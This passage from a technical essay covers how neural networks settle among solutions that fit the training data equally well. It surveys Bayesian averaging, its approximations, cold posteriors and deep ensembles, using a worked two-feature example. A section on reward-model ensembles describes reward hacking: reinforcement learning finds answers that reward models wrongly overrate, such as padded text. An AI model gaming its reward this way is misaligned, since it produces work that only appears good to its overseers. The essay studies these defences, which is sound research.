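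Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell whether a frontier model's response to an unusual situation is typical of its training procedure or specific to one run. Larger Pythia models reconverged faster, which is some reason to expect less variation at frontier scale, but that result concerns ordinary text, and the trend was reversed in Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment. A few extra runs would not settle the question either. If one pretraining run in 20 produced a dangerous solution that passed the usual tests, there would be an 86% chance that none of three runs produced it, and a 60% chance that none of ten did.

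## Averaging over solutions with Bayesian inference

Repeating a training run turns up a few of the solutions that fit the data. Bayesian inference tries to take account of all of them by giving each one a weight and averaging their predictions. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w)·p(w) / p(D).

Here w is one setting of the network's weights and D is the training data. The prior, p(w), is the plausibility of that setting before seeing the data. Maximum likelihood training maximises the likelihood, p(D | w). The left-hand side is the posterior, and dividing by p(D), the likelihood averaged over the prior, makes it add up to 1.

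For a new input x, the posterior predictive is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w)·p(w | D) dw.

Bayesian inference averages the probability that each parameter setting gives to the answer y, weighted by the setting's posterior probability. Settings that compute the same function cause no trouble, because their posterior probabilities add up to that function's posterior probability.

### Why the data cannot break a tie

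For two explanations A and B, the term p(D) cancels and leaves

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(D | A) / p(D | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)].

If A and B fit the data equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data that they fit equally well leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a developer considers the shape rule three times as plausible as the background rule. After a million photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities, the odds are still 3 to 1, because both rules predict those labels equally well. If each rule gives its own answer a probability of 1, their weighted average gives a 75% probability of "bird" for the photograph of a bird in the street. Now suppose the developer adds one such photograph, labelled "bird". If the shape rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the background rule gives it 0.01, the odds rise to 297 to 1.

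The same holds for rain and umbrellas. Someone who puts the odds at 9 to 1 that rain causes umbrellas, rather than the reverse, should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 to rain after opening an umbrella. No amount of weather records will change this probability.

Bayesian inference therefore represents the ambiguity without resolving it. How well it represents the ambiguity depends on the prior. If the prior makes the correct explanation 1,000 times less probable than a rival that fits the data equally well, the averaged prediction will be almost as confidently wrong as the rival's.

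### The two-feature example with a prior

In the two-feature example, let w1 and w2 have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance σ². Their sum and difference are then independent and normal, each with variance 2σ². The training data fix the sum at 1 and carry no information about the difference. The prediction at (1, −1) is the difference, so it has mean 0 and variance 2σ², as it did before training. At any input (a, b), the prediction has mean (a + b)/2 and variance (a − b)²σ²/2.

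| New input | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5σ² |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2σ² |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 18σ² |

The uncertainty grows as the two features move apart, as we would want, but its scale depends entirely on σ. At (1, −1), where the right answer is 1, the standard deviation is 1.4 if σ = 1 and 0.14 if σ = 0.1. That puts the right answer within one standard deviation of the mean prediction in the first case, but seven standard deviations away in the second.

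The data offer a partial check on σ. A prior with σ = 0.1 also implies that the sum of the weights should be close to 0, but the sum is 1. Choosing σ to make that sum as probable as possible gives σ² = ½ and a standard deviation of 1 at (1, −1). This works only if the difference between the weights has the same spread as their sum, which is another assumption the data cannot test.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights corresponds to keeping only the most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Here that is (½, ½), which also predicts 0 at (1, −1) but includes no uncertainty about the weights.

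### Sampling the posterior at full scale

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a real network. Trying ten values of each weight takes 100 evaluations for two weights and 10^1,000,000 for a million. Researchers instead sample a manageable number of weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and average the resulting predictions.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior more faithfully than any other method in use. It treats the posterior as a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower, places a particle at the current weights and gives it a random push. It then simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, each using the gradient over the whole training set. A final test accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. If the method runs for long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior.

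Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for long enough to sample the posterior well takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run it on a 20-layer image classifier with 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping 240 per chain. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They presented the method as a tool for research, not for building products.

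On new photographs like those in the training set, the averaged predictions beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks in both accuracy and likelihood. Some individual samples were very overconfident. For certain photographs, samples from the same chain varied between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0, and only their average was sensible.

Whether the chains had covered the posterior is less clear. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, one chain captured nearly as much variety as all three together. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples on corrupted photographs and found that the chains differed by up to 8% in accuracy, noticeably more than the samples within each chain did. One chain was less robust than the other two to every corruption in the comparison. The predictions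 under distribution shift therefore depended partly on where the chain had started.

### Cheaper approximations

Variational inference uses optimisation instead of sampling to find the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. The popular mean-field version gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. This reduces computation, but the approximation cannot represent correlations between weights.

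*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies this using linear regression on data with x1 = x2, so its results apply directly to the two-feature example. The exact posterior is a long, thin ridge along the line w1 + w2 = 1. Two independent normal distributions can't form a tilted ridge, so the closest fit is a small, round distribution inside it. The table shows the variance of the prediction, excluding noise, calculated from the paper's formulas with σ = 1, every training example at (1, 1), and target noise with a standard deviation of 1.

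| Training examples | At (1, 1), exact | At (1, 1), mean-field | At (1, −1), exact | At (1, −1), mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 2 | 0.0020 |

In the last column, the mean-field prediction at (1, −1) is 0, which is wrong. Confidence in it rises with every additional example, even though none of those examples gives any information about the correct output there. On familiar inputs, by contrast, the method is slightly underconfident.

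With many features, the mean-field method can overestimate the variance for familiar inputs. Suppose 1,024 features always agree and each training input has an overall length of 1. After 99 examples, the exact variance for a familiar input of length 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.01, but the mean-field variance is still 0.91. Odgers and colleagues prove that as the number of features goes to infinity, with the inputs' overall length fixed, the data may end up having no effect on the method's uncertainty estimates. They also trained two small networks on a sine curve and found that the wider one's predictions were much less certain where it had data.

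The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around a trained network's weights, using the curvature of the loss to set its width in each direction. In the two-feature example, it recovers the ridge exactly. For a million weights, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so developers usually keep only part of it. Keeping only the diagonal gives the same variances as the mean-field columns above.

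The Laplace approximation describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that this is the main weakness of both Laplace and most variational methods, because parameter settings from one region of low loss tend to make very similar predictions. They consider an ensemble of separately trained networks closer to the Bayesian average than many methods that are called Bayesian.

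Researchers applying Bayesian methods to language models have mostly confined them to adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trained such an adapter on school-level science questions and compared it with a Laplace approximation on other subjects. The Bayesian-LoRA adapter was more accurate on five of six shifted test sets. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller than Laplace's on computer science (11.1 percentage points), health (12.9) and law (16.5), but larger on engineering (20.4, compared with 12.8 for Laplace). Laplace was also better calibrated on the original questions and under small shifts.

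Errors of 11 to 20 points are still large for a method meant to estimate confidence accurately. The method also treats the billions of frozen weights from a single pretraining run as certain, so its uncertainty doesn't include whatever another pretraining seed would have changed. No improvement to the adapter would remove this limit.

### Cold posteriors

In 2020, some researchers began to doubt that the exact posterior was worth approximating. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from altered versions of it,

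p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w)·p(w)]^(1/T),

where T is a temperature. At T = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior. Below 1, it concentrates on the most probable settings, as if the data set contained 1/T copies of every example and the prior were narrower too. A classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs did worse at T = 1 than a single network trained in the ordinary way. It improved greatly once T fell below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 beat the single network. A classifier of film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. When they looked back through the literature, they could not find a published example of Bayesian deep learning that worked well at T = 1, and in at least one earlier paper the low temperature was a programming mistake that nobody had noticed.

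Among solutions with equal likelihood, cooling raises the prior odds to the power 1/T, so odds of 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1 at T = 0.1. In the two-feature example, the variance at (1, −1) becomes 2σ²T. With σ = 1 and T = 0.01, cooling removes most of the uncertainty that averaging was supposed to preserve, and the right answer is again seven standard deviations away.

The full-scale sampling study by Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling is not always necessary. T = 1 gave the best accuracy on film reviews, and the benefit of cooling on photographs disappeared without data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain why augmentation matters here. The usual likelihood for classification treats each label as surprisingly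 weak evidence. If every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, then seeing one label in a 100-class problem raises the expected probability of that class from 1% to only 2/101, or about 2%. Augmentation weakens the evidence further. But the labels in CIFAR-10 are almost all correct, so a developer should want the network to be nearly certain of them, and cooling is a crude way to express that confidence. Kapoor and colleagues built a likelihood that lets the developer specify how much label noise to expect, and at T = 1 it performed as well as cooling or better. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, had already proposed that standard models assume far too much label noise.

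This probably explains most of the effect for images, but it doesn't explain all of it. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which some models still showed the effect without augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found the effect in reinforcement learning. Agents that tracked uncertainty about the value of their actions had higher average scores over 50 seeds at lower temperatures on a set of small video games.

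Odgers and colleagues add an explanation that doesn't assume a flawed prior or likelihood. Mean-field inference overestimates uncertainty on familiar inputs, and cooling corrects that. On real regression data, the temperature T that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar inputs and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones. Developers normally tune T on held-out data from the training distribution, so they will tend to pick a value that makes the network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

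### When averaging does worse than one network

But the same sampling study also found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the worst of the methods compared on corrupted photographs, and that a single ordinary network beat it at high levels of corruption. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), reports that on heavily pixelated photographs the Bayesian average got 44% right and the single MAP network got 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than 5 points better on clean ones.

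The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. These pixels have the value 0, so the first-layer weights that multiply them don't affect any training prediction. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. MAP training pushes them to zero because it penalizes large weights. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero in testing, the MAP network multiplies it by zero, while each sampled network multiplies it by different random weights.

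In a linear model, the random effects cancel in the average, so the mean prediction at (1, −1) is 0, the same as MAP gives. They don't cancel in a ReLU network. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on a clean digit, and a corner pixel rises from 0 to 5. If the pixel's weight w is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's output becomes max(0, 1 + 5w). The ReLU turns negative values into zeros but keeps positive ones, so the average over samples is about 2.5, while the MAP network still outputs 1.

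Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior equals the prior along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. Dead pixels are one example, and inputs that always satisfy x1 = x2 are another. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs nearly satisfy many such constraints, and noise breaks them. With one choice of prior, a convolutional Bayesian network did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or altered brightness, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but hurt in other cases, with little gain on average.

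These results reflect the prior and the choice of test sets, not a fault in Bayes' rule. Under the usual prior, a feature that never varied in training is likely to matter as much as any other. In the corrupted test sets, every picture keeps its original label, so ignoring the new variation is always correct. A test set where the new variation mattered, such as one full of birds in streets, could easily reverse the ranking.

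This also helps explain why so many reports find that Bayesian methods improve robustness. The approximations are mostly closer to MAP than to the posterior. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found that a sampler with predictions close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also collapsed under severe corruption, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does, while an ensemble did better at every level of corruption. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison covered here, tested nine approximate methods on recordings of sleeping rodents, with five test sets that changed the genotype, the laboratory or the species. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration under shift and helped only modestly on familiar data. Methods that combined solutions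 from several regions of low loss did best. This is good evidence for averaging over several trained networks, but not evidence that the exact posterior would have done better still.

Even accurate sampling from the posterior does not guarantee appropriate uncertainty. In a regression test on input regions left out of training, *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate than the mean-field methods but overconfident. It also required the most computation of any method tested.

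### Repairs that pull in opposite directions

Izmailov and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior, which gives first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on most corruptions, though they still did worse than a single MAP network when the contrast changed.

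In the two-feature example, the inputs never vary along (1, −1), so EmpCov gives the prediction at that point a variance of 2ε. With ε = 0.0001, the network predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The network is robust because its prior treats the difference between the features as irrelevant, but it would therefore assign almost no probability to the right answer.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers much the same situation, a feature that is nearly constant in training, but argues that predictions should become less certain when the feature takes a new value. Its prior adapts to the new inputs, which widens the uncertainty for those far from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods, but fitting the model requires examples of shifted inputs.

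Both papers' approaches are sensible for the kind of shift they address. The training data can't show whether new variation will matter, so a developer who uses EmpCov is assuming that it is noise, while one who widens the prior allows that it might be important.

Neither repair would move the mean prediction at (1, −1) from 0 to 1, because that requires a prior that favours the right rule. If the priors on w1 and w2 have means m1 and m2, the mean prediction at (1, −1) is m1 − m2. Someone who expected shape to matter and background not to could set these means to 1 and 0 and get the right answer. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tries to extract such priors from a language model. It removes certain categories or ranges from a training set to create a distribution shift, then measures how far the priors make up for the missing data. The approach makes sense for tables whose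 columns have familiar meanings, but the choice between equally fitting solutions then depends on another network, whose own training had the same ambiguities.

### Averaging that a network learns from many tasks

There may be a way to get Bayesian averaging out of ordinary maximum likelihood. Instead of training on one task, train on a great many. For each, draw a rule f from some distribution p(f), generate a few examples D from it and ask the network to predict the answer y to a new input x, given D as part of its input. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best possible prediction is the true frequency of y among all the tasks that could have produced those examples. That frequency is

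∫ p(y | x, f)·p(f | D) df,

the posterior predictive, with the mix of training tasks as the prior. Networks built this way are called prior-data fitted networks. The network's weights never change after training. It does the averaging in its forward pass, each time someone gives it a new set of examples.

Here a network does need to account for alternative solutions to minimize its loss. Suppose the examples in each of 1,000 tasks fit both the shape rule and the background rule, but the shape rule is correct in 900 tasks and the background rule in the other 100. If the two rules give different answers to the final question, the network gets the lowest loss by giving the shape rule's answer a probability of 90%. Giving that answer a probability near 100% would lead to a very high loss in the 100 tasks where it is wrong.

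A language model might be viewed the same way. On this view, each document is a small task with its own author, subject and purpose, and the opening paragraphs are evidence about all three. If the opening could belong to either satire or news, the model should spread its probability over continuations of both kinds.

The argument holds only if the rules give different answers to some of the training questions. If x1 = x2 in every question of every task, a network that always follows the background has the same loss as one that hedges. The ambiguity is then between ways of handling the rules rather than between the rules themselves.

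*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trained transformers on synthetic data sets to produce a posterior for a new data set, then tested them when the tasks in use didn't match the training tasks, for instance when the variance of a regression's coefficients changed from 1 to 2 or 4. Performance usually fell only a little, though in one scenario, shrinking both the mean and the variance of a prior caused a notable drop on every measure. The results are encouraging for moderate errors in the prior, but they concern changes of scale, which are a much milder test than a feature that never varied on its own in any training task.

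This kind of learned averaging also covers only uncertainty about the task in the prompt. The network that does the averaging is still one solution to its own training problem. Pythia models that differed only in their seeds often chose different answers, which would not happen if all language models had converged on the same posterior predictive. Those models were small, and larger ones may come closer to converging.

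### Networks that sample explanations

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed splitting the work of an end-to-end network between a world model, which generates explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by approximating the average over those explanations. They compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. If the explanations are similarly short, real data are needed only to identify them, and the inference machine can be trained on as many simulated examples as the available computing power allows.

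One suggested way to generate the explanations is to use a GFlowNet, which samples in proportion to reward. Setting the reward for each explanation A to p(D | A)·p(A) makes it sample from the posterior without calculating p(D). Two causal graphs with equal likelihoods and equal priors should then come up equally often, although a trained GFlowNet will only approximate this, as the one in the navigation task did.

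A world model that contains both the shape rule and the background rule can simulate a bird in the street under each. Unlike ordinary data, these simulations can give the inference machine training questions that separate the explanations, even if no photograph of a bird in the street exists. This works only if the world model has proposed both rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised problems, with explanations short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write out, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up.

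## Ensembles and networks trained to disagree

The simplest way to examine several solutions is to train several networks and compare them. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) described what became the standard method. A developer trains several networks, five by default, on the full data set with a proper scoring rule such as log-loss. Each network starts from its own random weights and processes the examples in its own order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities.

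Bagging, an older technique, trains each member of an ensemble on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initial weights and random data order gave the members enough variety. On ImageNet, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%.

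They also scored the members' disagreement by summing KL(p_m ‖ p_E) over the members, where p_m is one member's prediction and p_E is the average prediction. Dividing this sum by the number of members gives the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and 0.693 when it splits the probability evenly between two.

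| Two members' probability of "bird" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Two ensemble members might both assign a probability of 0.5 that a blurry photograph shows a bird. For a clear photograph of a bird in the street, they could assign 0.99 and 0.01 if one relies on shape and the other on background. The average is 0.5 for both photographs, so only the disagreement score distinguishes them.

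When an ensemble predicts a number, each member network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances, which estimates noise in the outcome, plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the members disagree.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Larger ensembles were less confident about the letters. The networks within an ensemble agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

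### Agreement that comes from the starting point

In the two-feature example, an ensemble can reproduce the Bayesian answer exactly. Training from initial weights (a, b) gives the prediction a − b at (1, −1). If every member draws a and b independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², the members' predictions have mean 0 and variance 2σ². The posterior predictive has the same mean and variance when that normal distribution is the prior. The match holds at every other input too.

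Five ensemble members are then independent samples from the posterior. Their spread is a rough estimate of the posterior's spread, typically off by about a third, but it isn't biased towards any particular rule.

The same calculation shows how an ensemble can be confident without evidence. The right answer at (1, −1) is 1, but the training data contain no information about it.

| How the members train | Standard deviation of their predictions at (1, −1) | Distance from the average to the right answer |
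|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| σ = 0.01 | 0.014 | 71 |
| σ = 1, then 50,000 steps with 0.01% weight decay | 0.0095 | 105 |

With small initial weights, all the members predict almost exactly 0. A Bayesian with an equally narrow prior would make the same mistake, but would at least have chosen that prior to express which rules are plausible. Developers usually choose the scale of the initial weights to make training run smoothly and add weight decay to improve test scores. Either choice can remove the disagreement the ensemble was supposed to reveal.

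Adding members wouldn't help, because they would also start near zero. Any other bias the members share, whether from the data, architecture or optimiser, can produce the same false agreement.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. In their view, Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the available networks is right and represents uncertainty about which one, whereas an ensemble combines several imperfect networks into a better one. Wilson and Izmailov reject this contrast because they see an ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average.

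They treat the average as an integral that a developer has to estimate from only 10 to 100 settings of the weights. The best settings fit well and compute different functions, because a second network that behaves like the first adds almost nothing to the estimate. Separate training runs tend to produce such networks. As evidence, they compare several methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the computationally intensive sampler that comes closest to the true posterior. On a small regression problem, 50 separately trained networks came closer to HMC's predictions than variational inference did. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, ensembles matched HMC much better than mean-field inference did, and about as well as sampling methods that need less computation than HMC.

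Some of the objections that Wilson and Izmailov answer are easy to dismiss. One is that an ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior as members are added, but neither does a Laplace approximation as one draws more samples from it. Another is that ensembles combine models instead of averaging over uncertainty. Wilson and Izmailov reply that an ensemble, like the posterior, collapses onto one model when the data identify it.

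Their reply to the objection that ensembles have no prior is less convincing. They say each member is a maximum a posteriori solution, so the penalty on large weights serves as the prior. In the two-feature example, that penalty leaves only one best solution, (½, ½), so every network in such an ensemble would be identical, while the posterior has a standard deviation of 1.4 at (1, −1) when σ = 1. The ensemble matched the posterior only because its members were trained without a penalty and their final weights still depended on their initial weights.

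Wilson and Izmailov accept that an ensemble is a poor approximation of a posterior with a single peak, but they point out that neural network posteriors have many peaks. Each peak can still be a long ridge like the one in the two-feature example, and one network per peak doesn't show how far the ridge extends. Wilson and Izmailov recommend MultiSWAG, which places a normal distribution around each ensemble member and samples from all of these distributions.

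They also defend giving every member an equal vote, on the grounds that separate runs reach similar losses in similarly shaped regions. Equal votes make a solution's influence depend on how often training finds it. The developer who considers the shape rule three times as plausible as the background rule gives the bird in the street a 75% probability of being a bird. If nine seeds in ten lead to the background rule, a large ensemble would give it 10%. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that training tends to find solutions about as often as random weights would produce them, which supports treating the initial weights as a prior but doesn't make that prior sensible.

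Whether ensembles count as "Bayesian" therefore matters less than either side implies. They come closer to the posterior than mean-field inference does, but that is a modest achievement, and being closer doesn't always help. On some corrupted images, ensembles outperformed accurate samples from the posterior.

### Different functions, or just more capacity?

The case for ensembles depends on separate runs finding different functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested this with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The weights from two runs were nearly at right angles to each other. However, reordering a network's hidden units can also change the weights this much without changing the function, so the researchers compared predictions instead. They ran the networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten training categories, and measured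 how far the predictions diverged within groups of five networks.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Five separate runs | 0.384 |
| Five points in one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution fitted to one run, allowing some correlation between weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution fitted to one run, each weight separately | 0.034 |

The methods that explored the weights near one run's solution produced networks with different weights but similar predictions. Changing the initial weights added more variety than changing the data order. Fort and colleagues also connected separate runs by curved paths along which the loss stayed low, and found that the predictions still changed.

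Separate runs nevertheless disagreed less than they would have if their mistakes were independent, and this held for every network in the study. Two ten-class networks that are each 64% accurate, like the smallest ones tested, would disagree on 58% of photographs if their mistakes were independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes.

An ensemble of four also has four times as many weights as one of its members, so its advantage could come from size. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score, a measure of squared error in the predicted probabilities, of 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on a newer test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same photographs, with a correlation between their improvements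 of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles are unusually robust to shifted data. Across 137 single CIFAR-10 models and 78 single ImageNet models, accuracy on shifted photographs was almost a linear function of ordinary accuracy. Ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed nearly the same relationship. An ensemble did better on shifted data than one of its members, but no better than a single network with the same ordinary accuracy.

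Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, but each member was also less confident on the shifted ones. When they compared photographs with the same average confidence, members disagreed nearly as much on familiar data as on shifted data. Exact Bayesian inference, in a case where they could carry it out, gave more variation on shifted inputs even after they controlled for confidence in a similar way. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from the posterior.

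This is good evidence against using an ensemble for general robustness. It is weaker evidence about the ambiguity between solutions that fit equally well, because none of the test sets was designed to put familiar cues in conflict. When one member outputs 0.99 and another 0.01, neither member's confidence reveals a problem, and a larger network would only add another confident answer. Comparing the hundred BERT copies revealed differences in strategy that no single copy's score could have shown.

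In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) explain part of the earlier result mathematically. They study models that compute many random features of the input and train only the weights that combine them. If each model has more features than training examples and the trained weights start at zero, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. Disagreement between the members on an input therefore measures how much the prediction of a model of their size would change if the model became infinitely wide.

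In the special case where the features follow a normal distribution, the variance of the members' predictions is

r²·‖h‖² / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples, ‖h‖ measures the size of the function that the infinitely wide model learns, and r² is the Bayesian uncertainty at the input. The variance rises and falls with r² from one input to another, so it ranks inputs correctly. But its overall size is arbitrary. With six examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the variance to about a tenth, although the data are exactly the same. Doubling every target value quadruples it, which has no effect on r². With the ReLU features that networks commonly use, even the ranking can be wrong.

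The theorem depends on the trained weights starting at zero. In the two-feature example, where the features are fixed and the trained weights start at random values, the ensemble matches the Bayesian answer. Real networks have both random features and random starting weights, so they could behave like either model. In Dern and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks on house prices, an ensemble and a single larger network with the same total number of weights made similar errors, much as the theory predicts. They cite a concurrent study by Ruben and colleagues that also found little advantage for ensembles of random-feature models.

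Later results favouring ensembles, such as the 2026 comparison on recordings of sleeping rodents, don't necessarily conflict with this. Abe and colleagues did not dispute that an ensemble beats its own members, and they recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network when training a larger one is inconvenient.

### Ensembles of reward models

Whether ensemble members share errors matters most when another system searches for those errors. If a reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, reinforcement learning will tend to find it. This is called reward hacking.

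In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models as a defence against reward hacking, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of several finished answers. They first found that reward models trained on the same data are underspecified, and that optimising a language model against one did not improve its reward from another. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking.

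An invented example shows what an ensemble can catch. Three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits a quirk of one reward model | 12, 4, 3 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Padded, when all three overrate length | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

Using the lowest score instead of the average protects against a quirk in one model. But the scores can't be used to detect the padded answer, because all three models make the same mistake about it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that several kinds of reward hacking persisted in practice because every member of the ensemble had a similar pattern of errors.

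Shared pretraining probably explains why the fine-tuning seed gives less protection. Reward models built from the same pretrained network start with the same representations of text, so if pretraining links a writing style to quality, the link is likely to affect them all. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a related finding by Frankle and colleagues that runs which share the early part of training and then continue with different data orders can still end in weights joined by a straight line of low loss. A shared start doesn't always lead to similar networks, though, since the BERT copies differed only in fine-tuning and still learned very different strategies.

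Averaging reward models reduces error more when the models' errors are less correlated. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of M models has an error variance of s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). When ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of s², and fifty reduce it only to 51%. When ρ is 0.2, five models reduce it to 36%. Adding members therefore can't make up for a high correlation. Different pretraining seeds should lower ρ, but the members still share their architecture, training text and human judgements.

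Pretraining a large model several times takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several. One group gave a single shared network several output layers. Another compared this design with an ensemble of small adapters and found the adapters worked better against reward hacking. A third averaged the weights of reward models trained under different conditions and reported more reliable scores on unfamiliar answers.

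Output layers and adapters on one frozen network share whatever errors pretraining left in it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of sharing harmful. Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model, which may judge better but leaves no disagreement to measure.

### Making networks differ on purpose

If random seeds don't produce enough variety in an ensemble, researchers can train its members to differ. *How Good is a Single Basin?* mentions a method by D'Angelo and Fortuin that adds a repulsive term to push the members' weights or predictions apart. Pushing weights apart may accomplish little, because copies of one network with the hidden units reordered have distant weights but identical predictions.

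Teney and colleagues instead push apart the features that the networks use. Their method needs the labelled training data and a collection of unlabelled inputs, ideally of the kind the networks will meet in use. It trains several networks together to minimise the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary prediction loss
- for each pair of networks, the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which show how each prediction responds to small changes in the input
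- for each network, the squared distance between its input gradient and the closest direction in which natural inputs vary.

In the two-feature example, a network's input gradient is its pair of weights. If two networks fit the training data and predict c and d at (1, −1), their gradients are at right angles exactly when c·d = −1. The shape rule and the background rule meet this condition with predictions of 1 and −1, as do the weights (1.5, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) with predictions of 2 and −0.5. The penalty therefore guarantees that two such networks give predictions of opposite sign, but it doesn't guarantee that either one is right.

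The third term stops the networks from differing in useless ways. Because an image has thousands of pixels, two networks can have perpendicular gradients just by relying on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Any of the four was enough to predict the label during training, but only one was in each test. The table gives the accuracy of the best network for each test.

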